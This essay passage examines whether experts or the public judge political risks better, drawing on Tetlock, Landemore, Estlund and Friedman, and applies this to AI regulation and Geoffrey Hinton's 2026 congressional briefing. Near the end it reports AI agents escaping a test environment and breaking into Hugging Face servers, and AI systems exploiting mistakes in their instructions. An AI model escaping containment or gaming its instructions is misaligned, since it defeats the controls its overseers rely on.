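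Tetlock's findings bear only on the second claim. If Estlund is right, political experts would have no right to rule even if they had beaten every statistical model in the study.

Accuracy still matters to Estlund. In *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and colleagues, 2016), Landemore repeats his point that voting isn't the only way to treat citizens as equals. Tossing a coin or making someone "queen for a day" would also do so. Anyone who prefers elections to coin tosses therefore needs another reason, such as that elections lead to better decisions. Estlund claims only that democracy does better than chance, which is roughly the same baseline as the dart-throwing chimp to which Tetlock compared experts.

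### Are the many wiser than the few?

Landemore claims much more than Estlund. She argues that on most political questions a large and varied group is more likely to be right than any smaller group of its members chosen in advance. On her view, there is no need to explain why the wisest few shouldn't rule, because the whole group judges better than they do.

Landemore illustrates how discussion helps with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which nearly all the jurors at first want to convict. One juror, who grew up in the slums, knows that nobody would use a switchblade the way the prosecution claims. Landemore supports her argument with a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. Under certain conditions, including a hard problem and solvers who are all fairly capable, a varied group beats a group of the best individual solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the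 same places. The result comes from a model, and real legislatures may not meet its conditions.

Voting, in her account, works by cancelling errors. For guesses at a number, an exact formula describes this:

(group's error)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the group's guess)².

Suppose a party will win 50 seats, and three voters guess 30, 45 and 60. Their average guess is 45, so the group's squared error is 25. This equals the average of their individual squared errors, 175, minus the average squared distance of their guesses from 45, which is 150. Because that distance can't be negative, a group's squared error can never exceed its members' average squared error. But three specialists who guessed 48, 49 and 50 would together miss by only one seat, even though they hardly disagree. The public beats specialists only if its greater variety makes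 up for its larger errors, and the formula doesn't show that it does. Landemore also accepts that when most citizens share a mistake, majority voting makes it worse.

Equality by Lot's *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a friendly review of her later book on the same theme, says she cites Tetlock for the "averageness of the few". The reviewer wrongly adds that Tetlock found political and business elites about as accurate as laypeople. The undergraduates in his study did far worse than the experts, as did the members of the public in the 2022 tournament.

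Landemore doesn't need the claim, and she makes her case in her 2009 paper without citing Tetlock. Her theory is about groups, whereas most of his results are about individuals. To test it, researchers would have to compare the pooled forecasts of the public with those of specialists. The closest test so far is the tournament in which 802 members of the public, taken together, did as well as the average team of social scientists. That result supports her case more than anything in *Expert Political Judgment*, although simple rules did just as well as either group.

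Others use Tetlock more loosely. A writer on openDemocracy complains that economists missed a bubble in debt and asset prices that was obvious to everybody else, and cites Tetlock's book as evidence that expertise and good judgment don't go together. But nobody collected the public's forecasts beforehand. The experts Tetlock studied remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they actually had, and there's no reason to think the public's memory is better.

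Landemore also allows that different groups of experts may know best on different subjects, but she denies that any one group knows best on all of them, as an epistocracy would require. So her argument gives no reason to prefer the public's estimate of the risk from AI to the specialists'. A reader of the review pointed out that even if the public did know best, a ruling elite could ask a varied group for advice and then do as it pleased. Estlund's distinction between knowing and ruling therefore applies to crowds as well as to experts.

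### Tetlock against the technocrats

*Putting political experts to the test* draws the most sweeping conclusion from Tetlock's study. It accepts that he didn't test whether experts can foresee the effects of policies, because he would have had to know those effects himself. But it argues that people who can't predict something as simple as whether growth will fall within a broad range would do worse in charge of policy than dart-throwing chimps.

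A policy's effects are sometimes easier to predict than growth, though this argument assumes they are harder. Growth depends on nearly everything that happens in an economy, while the effect of a cigarette tax on smoking depends on much less. Climate scientists were similarly better at predicting how the atmosphere would respond to pollution than how much pollution there would be. Tetlock's chimp, which represents random guessing, also chose among three reasonable outcomes that he supplied. Choosing policies at random would likewise require somebody to draw up a list of reasonable ones, which is a large part of what government experts do.

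Paul Gunn cites that article but argues on different grounds. In *Against Epistocracy*, Gunn (2019) replies to the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose book *Against Democracy* argues that ignorant voters harm each other by choosing bad policies. Gunn reads Brennan as wanting to leave policy largely to social scientists, or to voters who pass a test of political knowledge. He asks why these people wouldn't make equally damaging mistakes, given that well-informed people tend to be dogmatic and social scientists disagree with one another. He adds that some justifications of democracy don't depend on results, so epistocracy would be unnecessary even if it worked.

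In *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, Reiss (2019) goes further and denies that superior political judgment exists. If political judgment includes forecasting, the evidence is against him. The Good Judgment Project volunteers who forecast best on early questions were still much more accurate on later ones than those who had forecast worst. Reiss's conclusion that governments should keep experts in check doesn't depend on his denial, and Estlund could accept that conclusion.

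Jeffrey Friedman's *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) suggests why knowledge might lead to dogmatism. Nobody can take in all the information about a society, so people need a theory, which makes some facts seem important and others irrelevant or absurd. The longer someone studies, the more supporting facts she collects and the surer she becomes, without ever deciding to close her mind. Friedman calls this the "spiral of conviction". According to Econlib's *ReadWithMe Power Without Knowledge 6 Problems with Epistocracy*, he expects the choice of advisers to make the problem worse, because scholars who doubt that they can predict behaviour don't volunteer advice, and politicians are most persuaded by the most dogmatic of those who do.

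Tetlock's hedgehogs fit this description well, especially because they did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality. So do the overconfident experts the media liked best. But his foxes don't fit it, and the Good Judgment Project found that people who knew more about politics were somewhat more accurate. Some experts seem to avoid the spiral, and scoring their forecasts is one way to identify them.

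Friedman's other main argument, as Gunn (2020) explains in *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory*, is that officials have to predict how the millions of people a law is meant to influence will interpret it, when those people have different ideas from the officials and from each other. This applies even in fields close to natural science, such as climate policy. Suppose a government orders AI companies to report any dangerous behaviour they find in their systems. One company might test its systems more carefully, while another might test less to have nothing to report. A computer scientist who understands the systems perfectly could still fail to foresee these responses.

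Friedman thinks that American voters are even less prepared than experts for policies that backfire, because they often find the solutions to social problems obvious and assume that a strong politician with good intentions will produce good results. He therefore doesn't conclude that ordinary citizens should take over. He also doesn't claim that government by experts does more harm than good overall, because nobody can know how large its future mistakes will be. He only ranks the alternatives, and his first choice is a society that makes it as easy as possible for people to leave situations that don't suit them. People can quit a bad job without knowing any economics, but they can't leave a catastrophe that affects the whole planet, so Friedman's preferred remedy helps least with the risks at issue here.

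### The experts' defenders

Caplan's defence of experts against misuse of Tetlock is more modest than its reputation suggests. In Econlib, he suggested that Tetlock's book should have stressed that "The experts have much to learn, but they also have much to teach." This is a reason to listen to experts that is compatible with Estlund's view that they have no right to rule. Tetlock agrees at least that his results give nobody a "license to ignore subject-matter experts", as he said in the Effective Altruism interview.

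Brennan wants to give the better informed more power. But in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Paul Gunn’s Forthcoming Hatchet Job in Critical Review* (2019), he denies making the argument Gunn attacks, that economists should rule because the public disagrees with them. He objects instead that many voters don't know basic facts, such as which party controls the Senate or what the parties want to do. He agrees with Gunn that the best-informed people are especially biased towards their own side. He also argues that if controversy among economists makes economics too doubtful to use in an argument about democracy, then controversy among philosophers does the same to philosophy, including the arguments in favour of democracy.

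This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that disagreement makes a whole field worthless, but it doesn't show that Brennan's alternative would work. *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) accepts much of his case against voters but suggests that the biggest problem with epistocracy may be that people don't know enough to run it well. For example, somebody would have to write the voters' exam and decide whether it should cover the constitution, economics or the history of slavery. *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), on the blog Crooked Timber, adds that experts, including Brennan, Caplan and the bloggers themselves, can be just as eager as ordinary citizens to seize on convenient facts.

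### If nobody can forecast well

If the strongest sceptics are right, nobody can forecast a catastrophe decades ahead. By Goldman's odds method, a warning or reassurance from someone with no skill multiplies the listener's odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. So a minister who hears that the forecasters are useless, and then treats the risk as negligible, must have thought it negligible already. She owes the public a reason for that view other than the forecasters' ignorance. Their ignorance doesn't justify alarm either, since a danger isn't likely just because nobody can rule it out.

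Superforecasters, whom some people would have decide instead, have no better record on the distant future than the specialists they would replace, because most of the questions that earned them their reputation closed within about a year. Giving them power would also make their forecasts harder to score. If a forecaster predicts that a technology will cause disaster and then bans it, she will never find out whether she was right. Estlund's objection applies to superforecasters too, because citizens could reasonably ask why skill at predicting elections and ceasefires entitles anyone to weigh their jobs against their safety.

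### Policies that hold up across forecasts

Another response is to choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever forecast is true. A town that doesn't know how high the next flood will be can keep houses off the lowest land and build a wall that it can raise later. Neither step is ideal for any particular flood, but residents won't deeply regret them after a small flood or a large one.

Two American proposals from September 2026 show how this might apply to AI. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and stop advanced AI development until safety rules exist.

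The table compares a shutdown rule, a pause and no new rules, using invented losses in an arbitrary unit. A policy's "regret" is how much worse it does than the best policy for the same case.

| Policy | Loss if the danger is small | Loss if the danger is large | Loss if rules drive the work to less careful countries | Largest regret in the first two cases | Largest regret in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
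| No new rules | 0 | 100 | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Shutdown rule | 5 | 50 | 90 | 15 | 70 |
| Pause | 35 | 35 | 110 | 35 | 90 |

If only the first two cases are possible, the shutdown rule is never far from the best choice, and it has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the danger is large is between about 9 and 67 percent. A government could adopt the rule without settling whether that chance is 15 or 50 percent, so people who disagree widely about the risk could agree on it. This is the strongest argument for such policies, and it greatly reduces the need for authoritative forecasts.

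Minimizing the worst regret doesn't entirely remove the need to judge probabilities. A person who puts the chance at 2 percent would still do better with no new rules. The third case is a bigger problem, because adding it to the table reverses the choice. Having no new rules then gives the smallest worst regret, even though nobody has said how likely the third case is. An imaginative opponent of any policy can always think of a case in which it backfires. To keep the comparison sensible, somebody has to leave out the far-fetched cases, which means judging how probable they are.

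Assigning rough probabilities makes the decision less fragile. Suppose a small danger is four times as likely as a large one if the third case doesn't arise. The expected loss is then 20 with no new rules and 14 with the shutdown rule. The rule has the lower expected loss until the chance of the third case reaches about 8 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think restrictions on AI would probably increase the danger, would put that chance well above 8 percent. The argument would then be about how companies and foreign governments respond to regulation, and a specialist in neural networks has no special authority on that question.

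### Hinton's year

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that Hinton would speak to senators on 16 September, along with Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who also warn about AI. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), citing NBC News, says that someone at a closed-door briefing with members of Congress asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to act. He answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year."

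Hinton gave several reasons, some of them factual, and they don't all deserve the same deference. He said that AI is now designing better AI, and he called a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a "little Chernobyl". AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity research had escaped their controlled environment and got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Listeners don't have to take Hinton's word for this, because OpenAI has said that its agents did things humans had not directly commanded. His judgment of what AI systems can do today deserves a good deal of trust, but "designing better AI" could mean anything from helping human researchers to replacing them, and lawmakers should ask which he means. His comparison with Chernobyl is a judgment about how serious the break-in was and carries no special authority.

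Hinton also said that many researchers now expect superintelligence within a few years, where people used to say 30 or 50. Surveys show he is right that the expected dates have moved closer. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better than people, and superintelligence is a higher bar. So "a few years" is the view of some researchers but a poor description of the field as a whole.

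Hinton's causal claim is that AI "is going to get out of control unless we do something." Specialists have earned some deference on how this could happen, since they predicted that AI systems would exploit mistakes in their instructions and experiments have confirmed it. The break-in is further evidence that agents can escape a particular enclosure, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop a much more capable system, and no experiment has tested that. Hinton can explain why he expects people to be unable to stop one, and lawmakers should judge his explanation by how well he answers other specialists' objections.

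The year itself deserves the least deference. No one could score it as a forecast, because nothing that happens by September 2027 would show whether time had run out. It also combines an estimate of how soon AI might escape control with an estimate of how long it takes to make a law that works. If a law needs two years to pass and take effect, Congress has one year if the danger is three years away, or ten years if it is twelve years away. Hinton has no record of dating the danger accurately, and the members of Congress in the room knew more than he did about how long laws take. They could still decide to start early in case the shorter estimate is right, but that decision would depend on the drawbacks of early action and whether they could undo it.

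Finally, Hinton said, "We need to slow down." People who have studied how companies respond to regulation deserve more deference than he does on whether slowing down would work, and he deserves no more than any other citizen on whether it would be worth the sacrifice. Someone who believed everything else he said could still support the Lieu and Moran bill over Sanders's, because the bills differ in how much they would sacrifice for safety.

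Hinton advised elected politicians and didn't claim a right to make that choice himself. Even a firm opponent of epistocracy can accept that. But the briefing was private, and a law that slows AI would bind people who didn't hear it. Its supporters in Congress would need to give those people the reasons for it in public, where other specialists could challenge them.
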